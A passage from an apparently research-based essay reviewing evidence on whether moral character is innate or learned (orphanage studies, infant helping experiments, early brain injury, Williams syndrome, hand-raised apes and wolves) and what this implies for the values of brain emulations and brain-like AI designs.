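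Kumsta and colleagues conclude that deprivation can produce callous traits, and think that genes probably had little influence on the traits in this sample. Their data alone don't establish either point. They published no comparison with the UK adoptees' callousness, and the high scorers had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the others, although the difference was close to significant ($p = 0.08$). The Bucharest trial is better evidence than their own study that deprivation can produce callous traits.

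Of the 22 adolescents whose parents rated them as highly callous and who had a psychiatric assessment, 19 did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent behaviour such as aggression, theft and serious rule-breaking. The adoptive homes may have kept callousness from turning into misconduct, or callousness that comes from deprivation may be a different condition from the strongly heritable kind that twin studies found in some antisocial children.

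Pasalich and colleagues describe two kinds of callousness. Some children inherit weak emotional reactions, while others have normal or even strong reactions but learn to switch them off because they are too painful. The second kind tends to go with anxiety and depression. The Romanian adoptees don't fit the second kind perfectly, since at 15 those who scored high for callousness had no more anxiety or depression than the rest. They had lower IQs (an average of 88.7 against 98.2) and more often had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so some of them may have been inattentive to other people's feelings rather than indifferent.

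### Friendliness without attachment

Some of the adoptees also showed what Michael Rutter and colleagues called quasi-autism. These children resembled children with autism, but they communicated more flexibly and approached people, often strangers, more readily. Among adoptees who had spent at least six months in an institution, quasi-autism and indiscriminate friendliness were each associated with higher parental ratings of callousness at age 15.

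A child can be both unusually friendly and unusually callous. Going off with a stranger doesn't require any interest in what the stranger feels, and a child who treats everyone alike may not care about anyone in particular. But indiscriminately friendly children aren't always callous. In a clinic sample of 20 children with attachment problems, all 15 who were both withdrawn from caregivers and indiscriminately friendly had significant callous traits, while none of the five who were only indiscriminately friendly did. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests that callousness is more closely related to failing to seek comfort than to friendliness.

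*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) followed the adoptees into young adulthood. Indiscriminate friendliness, autistic-like symptoms and attention problems persisted strongly. Barbara Maughan, one of the researchers, reports in *Long-term sequelae of early deprivation* that the adoptees recovered more from early cognitive impairments, and that emotional problems tended to appear later, perhaps because early difficulties had led to new ones or because deprivation had left the adoptees more vulnerable to stress.

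Callousness didn't obviously fade either. Pasalich and colleagues estimate that, as young adults, adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution averaged 29.4 on their parents' ratings of callousness. The average at age 15 was slightly lower, at 26.1, but that group included less deprived children, so the difference doesn't show that anyone became more callous. At about 23, adoptees who were still indiscriminately friendly had more callous traits than equally deprived adoptees who weren't.

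### How far the two projects agree

In both projects, parents' or caregivers' ratings of the children's callousness averaged above the cut-off, many children had trouble forming ordinary attachments, and friendliness towards strangers was slow to change even in a good home.

They seem to disagree about whether callous children are also antisocial. Humphreys and colleagues found that callous traits went with conduct disorder at 12, whereas Kumsta and colleagues found no significant association at 15. But only seven of the 120 adolescents in the parents' part of that analysis had conduct disorder, and three of the seven were in the high-callousness group. The odds of a high rating were therefore

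$$\frac{3/4}{19/94} \approx 3.7$$

times as great for adolescents with conduct disorder as for those without. With seven cases this could easily be chance, and the adolescents' own ratings pointed slightly the other way. So the British study was too small to find an association of ordinary size, and it doesn't count for much against the Bucharest result.

More importantly, the Bucharest trial shows that an earlier move to a good foster home caused better outcomes. The British study has no equivalent test, but it shows which effects of early deprivation remain after a much bigger and more permanent improvement in a child's surroundings.

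The effects of the Bucharest trial lasted into late adolescence. When the researchers combined more than 7,000 measurements from infancy to the age of 16 to 18, the foster group had higher IQs, better physical growth and fewer signs of attachment disorders. The benefits for IQ and attachment disorders were between 0.35 and 0.60 standard deviations. Aggressive and disruptive behaviour improved too, but only in adolescence. Among the foster children, the age at which they were placed and whether they stayed with the same family were also related to how well they did in several areas, though the trial randomised neither.

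*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that benefit at age 16, and PsyPost describes research by Megan Hare and colleagues that found better everyday functioning in the foster group at 18. In *Caregiving Quality and Adolescent Cortical Structure*, better early caregiving helped explain the effect of foster care on cortical thickness in adolescence. These results are encouraging, but they add only indirectly to the finding about callousness, because calm and competent people aren't necessarily kind.

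### Feral children

Children who grew up almost entirely without people seem to offer a more extreme test. The best-known case is Victor of Aveyron, a boy of about 12 who came out of the woods in southern France in 1800 and never learned to speak properly. Another is Genie, a 13-year-old girl whom the authorities in California discovered in 1970. Her father had kept her shut away for most of her life.

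Cases like Victor's and Genie's are weak evidence because they have the same problems that Bos and colleagues describe in earlier orphanage studies, but to a far greater degree. Nobody knows what Victor was like as a baby. His family may have abandoned him because he was already disabled, in which case the disability might explain what people later blamed on isolation. Scholars have had a similar argument about Genie. The Bucharest researchers could examine 187 children and exclude the 51 with obvious medical conditions, but nobody can do that for a child whose early history is lost. There is also no comparison group, and the few famous cases became famous because they were strange. Genie was also severely abused during her isolation. If a feral child turned out callous, we couldn't tell whether isolation, abuse or an earlier disability was responsible.

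### What the three views can make of it

The Romanian evidence rules out the idea that moral concern develops normally however a child is treated, and it counts just as strongly against the idea that concern comes only from good care. About 40 percent of the British adoptees scored at or below the cut-off on their parents' ratings, by the rough estimate above, and about 70 percent did on their own ratings. Pasalich and colleagues note that many children in foster or institutional care show normal empathy for their age. Most of these children eventually got a family, so we can't tell from this research how many would have come to care about others without one.

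Both findings are compatible with view one. Yudkowsky expects the built-in machinery to respond to treatment, and it can't respond to care that a child never receives. Children whom no one had consistently cared for still approached the stranger at the door who offered them attention, which looks like a social drive that survived without a regular caregiver to direct it at. But a defender of view two could call it a simple liking for attention, or a habit that is useful where staff come and go. Every child in these studies presumably had human drives of some sort, so the studies can't show what would happen to a learner without such drives.

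The importance of comfort supports view two. Heyes would expect babies to match feelings less readily if adults seldom mirrored their own, and Turner and Pope would expect a weaker interest in other people if other people had seldom been rewarding. They could also explain why so many deprived children still care about others. Heyes's figures imply that adults in Western families copy a baby 300 times a day. If adults in an institution did so only a tenth as often, a fraction I invented for illustration, the baby would still have nearly 11,000 chances a year to connect its feelings with someone else's face. But this explanation is a little too convenient. A theory that can explain both the harm and the recovery needs to predict how much practice is enough, and nobody has yet said how much that is.

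Deprivation may also have changed the brain itself, which would blur the line between architecture and upbringing. Bos and colleagues cite a scanning study of adopted children with a history of institutional care, which found weaker connections in regions involved in thought and emotion. They also cite research in which such children had lower levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with affectionate behaviour, after contact with their caregivers. If neglect weakens a social drive, and doesn't just leave it untrained, then a later good home would have less to work with. This might explain why indiscriminate friendliness lasted into adulthood. It is an awkward result for Byrnes's suggestion that people mostly relearn their childhood habits as they go through life, although he makes an exception for extreme upbringings. (Deprivation is still very different from an injury to a particular part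 of the brain.)

The Romanian evidence bears most directly on view three, because its supporters have to decide how to bring up a machine. Byrnes suggests that an AGI could do much of its social learning by watching videos. Children in institutions can watch other people all day, but they lack someone who reliably notices them and responds. In the Bucharest trial, caregivers' response to distress was associated with less callousness in boys. This favours Jilk and colleagues' plan for plenty of positive human contact, or at least for a simulated caregiver who reacts. The evidence isn't decisive, since children in institutions also miss out on play, conversation and variety, and an AGI with copied drives might not need comfort as a toddler does. Engineers who accept the comparison should worry about the learner's early period even if they get its drives right.

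A machine could be more deprived than a child in an orphanage. The children in Bucharest had little individual care, but they heard people talk every day, lived among dozens of other children, and saw adults help, scold and ignore one another. Most had lived in a family by adolescence, and all had bodies that could be hungry or hurt. A machine could lack any of this, and one that learned only from text would lack nearly all of it except the language.

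## Infants, brain damage and hand-raised animals

Every child in the Romanian studies had a human brain, so researchers who want to know what that brain contributes have had to study other groups: infants who have had little time to learn, people with unusual brains who grew up in ordinary homes, and animals that people raised much like children.

Carruthers counts a trait's early appearance, its presence in all human groups and its likely usefulness to our ancestors as evidence that it is innate. But early appearance is evidence only if the infant has had little chance to learn, so the babies' age matters a great deal.

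### Helpers and hinderers

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known experiment in 2007. They showed babies of six and ten months a wooden shape with large eyes, the Climber, which tried to get up a hill and failed. In some scenes another shape, the Helper, pushed the Climber up from below, and in others a third shape, the Hinderer, pushed it back down. When the babies had watched often enough to lose interest, an experimenter offered them the Helper and the Hinderer to see which they would reach for.

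Of 28 babies, 26 reached for the Helper, including all 12 of the six-month-olds. Other babies watched a lifeless object being pushed in the same way and showed no preference, which suggested that the first group cared about the Climber's goal, not just upward movement.

Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The Climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies like bouncing, so they might have liked the Helper because they saw it alongside the bouncing. When the researchers made the Climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the Hinderer. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that Scarf's Climber had not kept its eyes on the top of the hill, so babies might not have known what it wanted. In her own tests, the direction of the Climber's gaze affected babies'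 choices more than the bouncing did.

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) describes two attempts to repeat a later version of the test, in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original study of that version, 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but neither attempt reproduced the preference. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, even though Hamlin had given the researchers detailed advice on how to run the test.

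The ManyBabies collaboration then ran a much larger test, described in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories showed videos of the hill scenes to 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and 567 gave usable data. About 49 percent of those who saw a Climber chose the Helper, and about 56 percent of those who saw a lifeless object chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

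If about 280 babies saw the Climber, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{280}} \approx 0.06,$$

or six percentage points either way. The true preference under these conditions is therefore very unlikely to be above 55 percent or so, compared with 93 percent in 2007.

Hamlin helped run the project, although it cast doubt on her own work. Another co-author, Michael Frank, warns in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) against concluding that the original finding was false. The sample of babies was very large, but they all saw the same set of videos, which might have had a flaw such as being too fast. In an earlier ManyBabies project, the choice of procedure affected the results much more than the choice of babies did. Frank admits that his alternative is also discouraging, because it would mean that a group of experts tried to design a good version of the test and failed.

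Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, acknowledge the failures but still think the preference is real, citing pooled analyses in which it still appears. They also tested 141 infants over Zoom with a different story, in which one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away. The infants looked longer at the puppet that returned it. But when the puppets acted out of character on the last of five occasions, the infants preferred the mostly helpful one in only one of the planned analyses. When the out-of-character act came first, they showed no preference.

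According to the notes for the It's Innate podcast episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory but not online. Nobody has explained why. A pooled analysis may also exaggerate an effect if researchers tend to publish their successes, which is a reason to give more weight to the one very large study whose researchers had to report whatever they found. The hill experiment now offers little support for an innate moral sense, even if another version turns out to work.

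### Five-day-old babies

Even a reliable preference at six months could have been learned, so Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested five-day-old babies in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. Newborns can't reach for a puppet, so the researchers played two looping videos side by side and timed how long the babies looked at each. In one video, a grey ball tried to climb a slope and a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom.

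The babies looked at the helping video for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering video for 30.1 seconds, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at helping. A second group of 18 gave almost the same result, and 14 again looked longer at helping. When the first ball never moved by itself, so that the second was only pushing an object, 6 of 18 babies looked longer at the upward push. In a simpler experiment, newborns also preferred to watch one ball approach another rather than move away.

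Hamlin, who worked on the study, points out in UBC's *Kindness counts* that five-day-olds sleep most of the time and see poorly at a distance, so they have probably never watched one person help another. That is a good argument that they didn't learn to look longer at the helping video. But the groups were small, and the repeat experiment omitted the lifeless-object control because the first author was changing universities. The repeat therefore confirmed that newborns look longer at the helping video, but not why.

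Looking longer at something also doesn't mean approving of it. In the helping video, the climbing ball ends up going where it had been trying to go, and newborns might find such coordinated movement easier or more pleasant to watch. Geraci and colleagues concede that these preferences could be social without being moral. An innate detector for friendly-looking movement would fit Byrnes's theory, in which the brainstem already directs a baby's attention to faces and voices. It would also fit Turner's view, because genes could specify the detector without having to locate any learned concept.

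Older infants may also use helping to learn about relationships. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) tested whether infants think a helper is nice in general or cares about the particular character it helps. Infants watched a small yellow sphere struggle to push a boulder up a hill while one character helped it and another got in its way. The paper's title indicates that infants infer that the helper cares about the sphere. Working out who cares about whom is very useful to an infant, but it doesn't necessarily involve judging anyone's conduct.

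### Concern and helping

How infants respond to someone in need is closer to moral character than what they like to watch. Geraci and colleagues cite research in which infants as young as three months showed concern for others in distress, and those who showed more concern tended to be more helpful later. Researchers have to judge concern from the face and voice, because three-month-olds have few other ways to show it. *The Development of Prosocial Attention Across Two Cultures* similarly describes children who are too young to help anyone themselves but already pay attention to whether other people get help.

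In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether toddlers would help an adult with tasks that no one was likely to have taught them. An adult the child hardly knew dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and tried to reach it but couldn't, or walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full. Of 24 toddlers aged 18 months, 22 helped at least once, usually within seconds and without thanks or a reward. They seldom picked up a peg that the adult had thrown down on purpose, so they weren't handing things over just because they enjoyed it.

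The same researchers later gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped. When the toys stopped, those children helped less than children who had never received any. Children who help only to get things should not behave this way, although smiles and company could still have rewarded both groups.

By 18 months, though, a child has had a lot of practice. At the rate Heyes reports for Western families, adults have copied its expressions more than 150,000 times. It has also handed many objects to delighted parents. Audun Dahl and colleagues found in 2017 that encouragement and praise made infants of 13 and 14 months help much more, but had no clear effect on slightly older infants. Parents seem to start the habit, which soon continues without their encouragement. Early helping is therefore good evidence that children take to helping easily and enjoy it for its own sake, but weaker evidence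 about how much of that enjoyment is innate.

### Brain damage in infancy

Some children with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, grow up in good homes. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two such people. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. The other was a 23-year-old man who had had a tumour removed when he was three months old. Both had well-adjusted siblings and college-educated parents who devoted a lot of time to them.

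The woman seemed to recover within days. When she was three, her parents noticed that punishment had hardly any effect on her. She later stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and had no friends. When she had a baby, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man was apathetic as a boy, and later ran up debts, stole and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed guilt or much empathy.

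Both had normal intelligence. But when Anderson's team gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten do. By contrast, people who suffer damage to the same area as adults often manage their lives badly but still know the rules. Few of the more than 25 such people the team had studied stole or were violent.

Another test, a card game, suggests what had gone wrong. Some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Most players learn to avoid these decks, and their palms start to sweat when they consider a risky one. Neither patient learned to avoid the bad decks or sweated in anticipation, though a sudden loud noise made both sweat normally. They could react to something unpleasant, but the prospect of it did not deter them. Anderson and his colleagues suggested that the damage had disrupted the brain's control over reward and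 punishment, and therefore everything children normally learn from them.

This is what Prinz's account of guilt would predict for a child who can't learn from punishment. The explanation doesn't require a part of the brain dedicated to morality, since the patients had as much trouble with cards as with people. The damaged area is also part of the cortex, and Byrnes thinks all knowledge in the cortex is learned. If he is right, the injury removed a place where a conscience would have formed, rather than an innate conscience.

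Two patients are a small sample, so later studies matter. In 2021, Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues reviewed 27 studies in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* and concluded that damage earlier in life tends to impair moral thinking more. The most useful comparison, by Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues in 2014, included eight people who had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, before age 17. They were more willing than healthy people to approve of breaking moral rules for their own benefit. People who had damaged the same region after age 30 rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did.

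Most studies of children also link brain damage to poorer moral reasoning. Among those that Lloyd and colleagues list, 16 children with frontal injuries reasoned less maturely about moral questions than 12 healthy children, and 15 with early frontal or temporal damage did worse than 15 without. Four studies covered young people with head injuries, but the review could not specify which parts of the brain were injured. One found no difference in moral maturity between 25 injured participants and 26 healthy controls, but two others, with 25 and 43 injured participants, found less mature reasoning. In the fourth, 15 injured young people mentioned fewer long-term moral consequences than 13 healthy ones did.

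These tests measure judgement, however, and a person can reason badly about dilemmas and still be kind. The detailed life histories come from a handful of patients who may not be typical. Researchers learned of two of them, described in a 1990 report, because a psychiatrist was already treating them for severely abnormal behaviour. People with the same injury but no such behaviour would probably never have been reported.

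The age effect is still striking, because young brains usually recover better. Children who lose the language areas, or even the whole left half of the cortex, often learn to speak quite well. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies in which earlier damage did less harm to general thinking but more to social and moral reasoning. According to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, distant parts of the brain may need input from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to develop normally. Someone injured later can also draw on what they learned while that area still worked.

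So a good home isn't enough for a child who can't learn from it in the usual way. This fits views one and two equally well, because under both, moral character depends on learning from reward and punishment.

### Callous children

Children with strong callous-unemotional traits have no obvious injury. Daniel Tranel, one of the Iowa researchers, notes in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* that a typical psychopath's brain looks normal on a structural scan. He leaves open whether genes, environment or both are responsible for psychopathy. Differences appear when researchers measure brain activity. In 2008 Abigail Marsh and colleagues showed frightened faces to 12 callous children with serious behaviour problems, 12 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 12 with neither. The amygdala, a region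 that responds strongly to signs of fear, responded less in the callous children.

A small difference in attention might explain much of this. Mark Dadds and colleagues found that boys with callous traits were bad at recognising fear in faces, but did about as well as other boys when told to look at the eyes. A baby who seldom looks at eyes would miss a large part of its upbringing, even in the same house as everyone else. Rachael Bedford and colleagues tested about 200 babies at five weeks and found that the less they followed a face relative to a red ball, the more callous they tended to be at two and a half.

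Adults with psychopathy may also have a capacity for empathy that they don't normally use. In a 2013 study by Harma Meffert and colleagues, 18 psychopathic offenders watched films of one hand hurting or caressing another. Brain areas that usually respond to other people's feelings were less active in them than in other men. When the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. This suggests that their empathy circuit is intact rather than missing, but that other people's feelings don't normally activate it, perhaps because those feelings don't matter much to them.

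This evidence is harder to interpret than an injury in a known place at a known age. Callous children are usually raised by the same parents who gave them their genes, and a cold child can make a warm parent give up. Years of harsh treatment could also change how the amygdala responds. A difference in the brain doesn't by itself show an innate cause, since everything a person learns changes the brain.

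### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome results from missing one copy of about 26 neighbouring genes on chromosome 7. The deletion usually first occurs in the egg or sperm, so most parents don't have it and raise the affected child much as they raise their other children.

Children with Williams syndrome are extremely sociable. They stare at faces as babies and run up to strangers as toddlers, and their parents often can't teach them to be wary. They tend to have mild or moderate intellectual disability and many anxieties, though fewer about people than about other things. In 2005, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned 13 people with Williams syndrome and normal intelligence. The participants' amygdalas reacted less than usual to threatening faces, but more than usual to threatening scenes without people.

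Some people have an extra copy of the same genes instead of a missing one. Carolyn Mervis and colleagues found that separation anxiety was far more common in children with the duplication than in children with Williams syndrome. Many children with the duplication also have severe social anxiety. Missing or extra copies of a few genes therefore seem to shift how people feel about company in roughly opposite directions, without any teaching.

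This is the best human evidence for an innate social drive, though the syndrome changes sociability rather than morality. In one experiment, children with the syndrome showed more concern than a comparison group when an adult pretended to have hurt her knee. But they often struggle to work out what others are thinking, and many have trouble keeping the friends they are eager to make. Their friendliness also looks much like that of the neglected Romanian children who walked off with a stranger, so an observer couldn't tell from the friendliness alone whether a deletion or neglect had caused it.

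### Chimpanzees in human homes

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee of seven and a half months, and raised her for nine months with their ten-month-old son, Donald. They dressed, fed and cuddled the two alike and tested them constantly. At first Gua was ahead, obeying more spoken commands than Donald, and she was very affectionate. She never learned to speak, but Donald began to imitate her food calls. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, who learned to produce about four words with great difficulty.

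Stories like these show that a human home can't turn a chimpanzee into a person, which few people doubted. Because chimpanzees differ from children in learning ability, vocal control and social drives all at once, the stories can't show which differences are responsible. Yudkowsky's example of a lizard at college has the same fault.

Comparisons between chimpanzees raised differently are more informative. In 1993 Tomasello and colleagues found that chimpanzees raised in a human-like environment copied a human adult's actions on objects much better than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, and about as well as young children did. Their upbringing had evidently changed how they learned from people.

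It is less clear that being raised by people changed how much the animals cared about others. Warneken and Tomasello gave their helping tasks to three young chimpanzees that people had raised. The chimpanzees fetched objects that a familiar human was reaching for, but didn't reliably help with more complicated problems. In a later study, chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary also fetched things for people they hardly knew, whether or not they got a reward. But when Joan Silk and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between getting food only for themselves and also feeding another chimpanzee without giving anything up, whether the other chimpanzee got food didn't seem to affect their choice. Later experiments with other procedures have sometimes found more generosity.

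So chimpanzees seem to have some readiness to help that doesn't depend on growing up in a human home. A home that gives a child a rich upbringing may even harm a chimpanzee by limiting its contact with other chimpanzees. In a 2014 study of 60 captive chimpanzees, Hani Freeman and Stephen Ross found that those with less contact with other chimpanzees in infancy groomed others less as adults.

### Wolves and dogs

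Wolves and dogs make a much better comparison. They are so closely related that they can interbreed, and they differ far less in learning ability than a chimpanzee and a child do. If people raise both in the same way and the animals turn out differently, the most likely reason is a difference in what they find rewarding or frightening.

Researchers in Budapest raised wolf and dog pups by hand from their first week, and each pup spent day and night with its own caregiver. At 16 weeks, József Topál and colleagues gave them a version of the attachment test that the Bucharest toddlers took. The dogs greeted and followed their caregiver more than a stranger, while the wolves hardly distinguished between the two.

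That result may not hold in general. In 2022 Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues in Sweden tested 10 wolves and 12 dogs that people had raised identically from the age of ten days. At 23 weeks, the wolves preferred the familiar person just as clearly as the dogs did, and her presence seemed to calm them when they were nervous. Wolves can apparently become attached to people if they have enough of the right contact, so the difference between the species is one of degree.

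The degree can be large, though. Hannah Salomons and colleagues (2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies. The wolves had spent far more time with people, who fed them by hand and slept beside them while most of the dogs were still with their mothers. Yet the dogs were about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger and were better at following a pointing finger to hidden food. Many of the dogs came from lines bred for service work, which probably widened the gap.

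Dogs' sociability may have a genetic link to Williams syndrome. In 2017 Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues compared 18 dogs with 10 wolves that were used to people. Variation in some of the genes that people with Williams syndrome lack was associated with how eagerly the animals sought human company. The sample was small for a genetic study, but it is plausible that domestication worked partly by adjusting a general desire for company.

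Friendliness to people doesn't make dogs kinder to one another. At the Wolf Science Center near Vienna, people hand-raise wolves and dogs in the same way, and the animals then live in packs of their own kind. Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues gave pairs of animals a tray of food that moved only if both pulled on a rope at the same time. Five of seven pairs of wolves moved the tray at least once without training, compared with one of eight pairs of dogs. Wolves hunt and raise pups together, whereas free-ranging dogs mostly scavenge alone.

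Breeders gave dogs a strong social drive, which dogs direct mainly at humans rather than other dogs. This supports the worry about view three that a copied drive might apply to the wrong things.

### A moral faculty or a few simple rewards

The brain injuries and the hand-raised wolves are the strongest evidence for view one's central claim, that the same upbringing has different effects on different brains. The wolves are also better evidence than Yudkowsky's own examples, because the animals being compared have roughly equal learning ability. Supporters of view two never denied that claim, however, and would readily count a liking for human company among the simple rewards.

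The two views disagree about whether some innate reward has to respond to what another person feels. Very little of the evidence helps settle this. Newborns might prefer to watch helping because of how the balls move. The Iowa patients had lost the ability to use reward and punishment in general. Williams syndrome and domestication change how attractive or alarming other individuals are, but a crude response to faces, voices and touch could explain that.

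The evidence on toddlers' helping and callous children is more relevant. A toddler who picks up a stranger's clothes peg seems to want the stranger to succeed, and most psychopathic men can apparently feel what others feel when asked to, but ordinarily don't. Both findings suggest that a person's own motivation normally responds to somebody else's state. But the toddler has had 18 months to learn this response, and the men have had several decades to unlearn it. Byrnes would attribute the response to an innate circuit, and Turner would attribute it to learning from thousands of smiles.

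The evidence is weakest for a specifically moral faculty, meaning innate rules or judgements about right and wrong. The best evidence for it was the babies' preference for helpers, which the largest test did not find. The injuries that most damage moral character also impair planning, money management and performance in card games. Humans may still have such a faculty, but these methods may be too imprecise to detect it, since accidents and tumours can damage several psychological functions at once.

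To separate the remaining possibilities, researchers would need a child with full human intelligence, an ordinary upbringing and a liking for smiles and company, but no innate response to other people's feelings. No known injury or genetic deletion produces such a child. Chimpanzees and wolves lack human intelligence, people with Williams syndrome are unusually sociable but often have less understanding, and callous children may have less liking for company as well as less response to feelings.

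## What an emulation or a neuromorphic AI would inherit

Engineers could build a mind that hasn't occurred in nature, with human intelligence but no innate response to other people's feelings. They might leave out that response on purpose or because they didn't know how to create it. They could also copy a whole human brain, including its drives and everything it has learned. The studies of people and animals have different implications for these two kinds of machine.

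### Copying what a brain does and how it does it

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

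A simulation of a kind person has learned what that person tends to say and do, and may go wrong in a situation unlike any in its data. A detailed enough emulation would contain whatever makes the person kind, even if its makers didn't know what that was.

### Five designs

An accurate emulation of a living adult would inherit the donor's drives and learning machinery. It would also inherit the effects of the donor's upbringing, because the brain stores what it has learned in the connections between neurons. The scan would copy the donor's kindness whether it came from genes, parents or luck, so the dispute over whether the cortex learns from scratch hardly matters for this design.

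Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that an emulation would start with the donor's values and personality and then develop through its own experience, so they care a great deal about who is uploaded first. Their ideal donor is a volunteer between 21 and 65 who avoids conflict, cares about everyone's welfare and has little interest in power. Questionnaires would be a poor way to find this person, since anyone who wanted power would have a reason to hide it. Feygin and colleagues would also get to know the candidates over a long training period, as NASA did with its first astronauts. This would be better than relying on questionnaires, but it couldn't show how a candidate would behave with abilities no human has had.

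An emulated infant would have human drives but few values, so somebody would have to raise it. The evidence from Romanian orphanages suggests that it would need a caregiver who responded to its distress. A laboratory that switched it on for a few hours of tests a day might be raising it in conditions closer to an institution than a home. Errors in the copy might also do more harm than they would in an emulated adult, just as damage to the prefrontal cortex does more harm in infancy than in adulthood. Williams syndrome suggests that even a small molecular error might change how the infant felt about people.

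Engineers might instead build a generic brain by combining data from many people. It would contain what nearly all human brains have in common, which twin studies can't detect. People don't all store the same knowledge in the same connections, so the generic brain couldn't contain much learned knowledge and would need an upbringing too.

A cortex-like learner with an engineer's own reward function would inherit only the brain's general learning system. It could learn from people and their books how to comfort or deceive someone, but its rewards would determine which it wanted to do. Byrnes expects it to be ruthless by default. Turner and Pope would be more hopeful if the engineer had included a liking for smiles and company. Hand-raised wolves are the nearest natural comparison, since they can become attached to people but are much less sociable with strangers than dogs are.

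On view three, engineers should build the same learner with reconstructed social drives. Byrnes doubts that anyone will reconstruct the drives completely, but suggests that engineers might realistically hope to understand the 20 percent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 percent of human social behaviour. The circuits they miss could include the ones that restrain the others, as he thinks pride restrains sympathy.

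Conventional AI running on neuromorphic chips would inherit no human drives. The hardware can affect how fast a program runs and how much energy it uses, but not what the program rewards.

| Design | From the architecture | From upbringing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of an adult | The donor's drives and learning machinery | The donor's learned values, already in place | Whatever the scan or the model leaves out, and usually a real body |
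| Emulation of an infant, or a generic brain | Human drives and learning machinery | Nearly everything, still to come | Learned values, and a family to teach them |
| Cortex-like learner with an engineer's reward function | General learning ability | Knowledge of people, and values shaped by the engineer's rewards | Human social drives |
| Cortex-like learner with reconstructed social drives | General learning ability and some human drives | Most of its values, still to come | Drives that the engineers didn't find or chose to omit, and a human body |
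| Neuromorphic chips running conventional AI | Neuron-like hardware | Whatever is in its training data | Human drives and human learning machinery |

### What a copy of an adult could lose

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) accepts that a sufficiently exact emulation would keep all of the donor's beliefs and desires, but he expects cruder technology to come first and to produce "a distorted human-ish mind". Distortions of the donor's drives would be the worst for moral character.

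An engineer who mainly wanted intelligence might emulate only the cortex and leave out the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places the social drives. The copy would begin with the donor's knowledge and habits of kindness, but nothing would reward those habits. In his reply to Millidge, Byrnes argued that concern for others fades unless something rewards it. If he is right, a cortex-only emulation that could still learn might start out kind and gradually stop being kind, and tests in its first week would not reveal the problem. Patients who kept their moral knowledge after adult brain injuries are weak evidence against this, because their injuries left the hypothalamus and brainstem in place.

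Copying the right regions might not be enough either. Electron microscopes show where neurons connect but reveal little about their chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has. Brains also use hundreds of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. An emulation would have to model oxytocin and others correctly, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors exist for only a small fraction of neuromodulators. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that some chemical signals bypass the synapses, so a wiring diagram doesn't predict how they spread. This has hindered attempts to model a roundworm, and nobody knows how much it matters in larger animals.

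The body is another likely omission. In Byrnes's theory, Anna feels for Ben by means of a predictor that learned from her own displeasure. Suppose that an emulation of Anna has no body, or a simulated one that never registers displeasure. The correct answer $y$ is then always zero, and his learning rule becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\hat{y}\,x.$$

Each time the emulation attends to its body and receives no signals, the predicted displeasure $\hat{y}$ shrinks. If it shrinks by 1 percent each time, then after 300 times it is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent, of its original size. The emulation would have learned that nothing hurts, and would stop responding to Ben's pain as well as to its own. This prediction depends on an unproven theory, and engineers could prevent the loss by simulating a body that sends the usual signals. People paralysed from the neck down still feel for others, but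 their brains continue to receive signals from the head, through the blood and along nerves that bypass the spinal cord.

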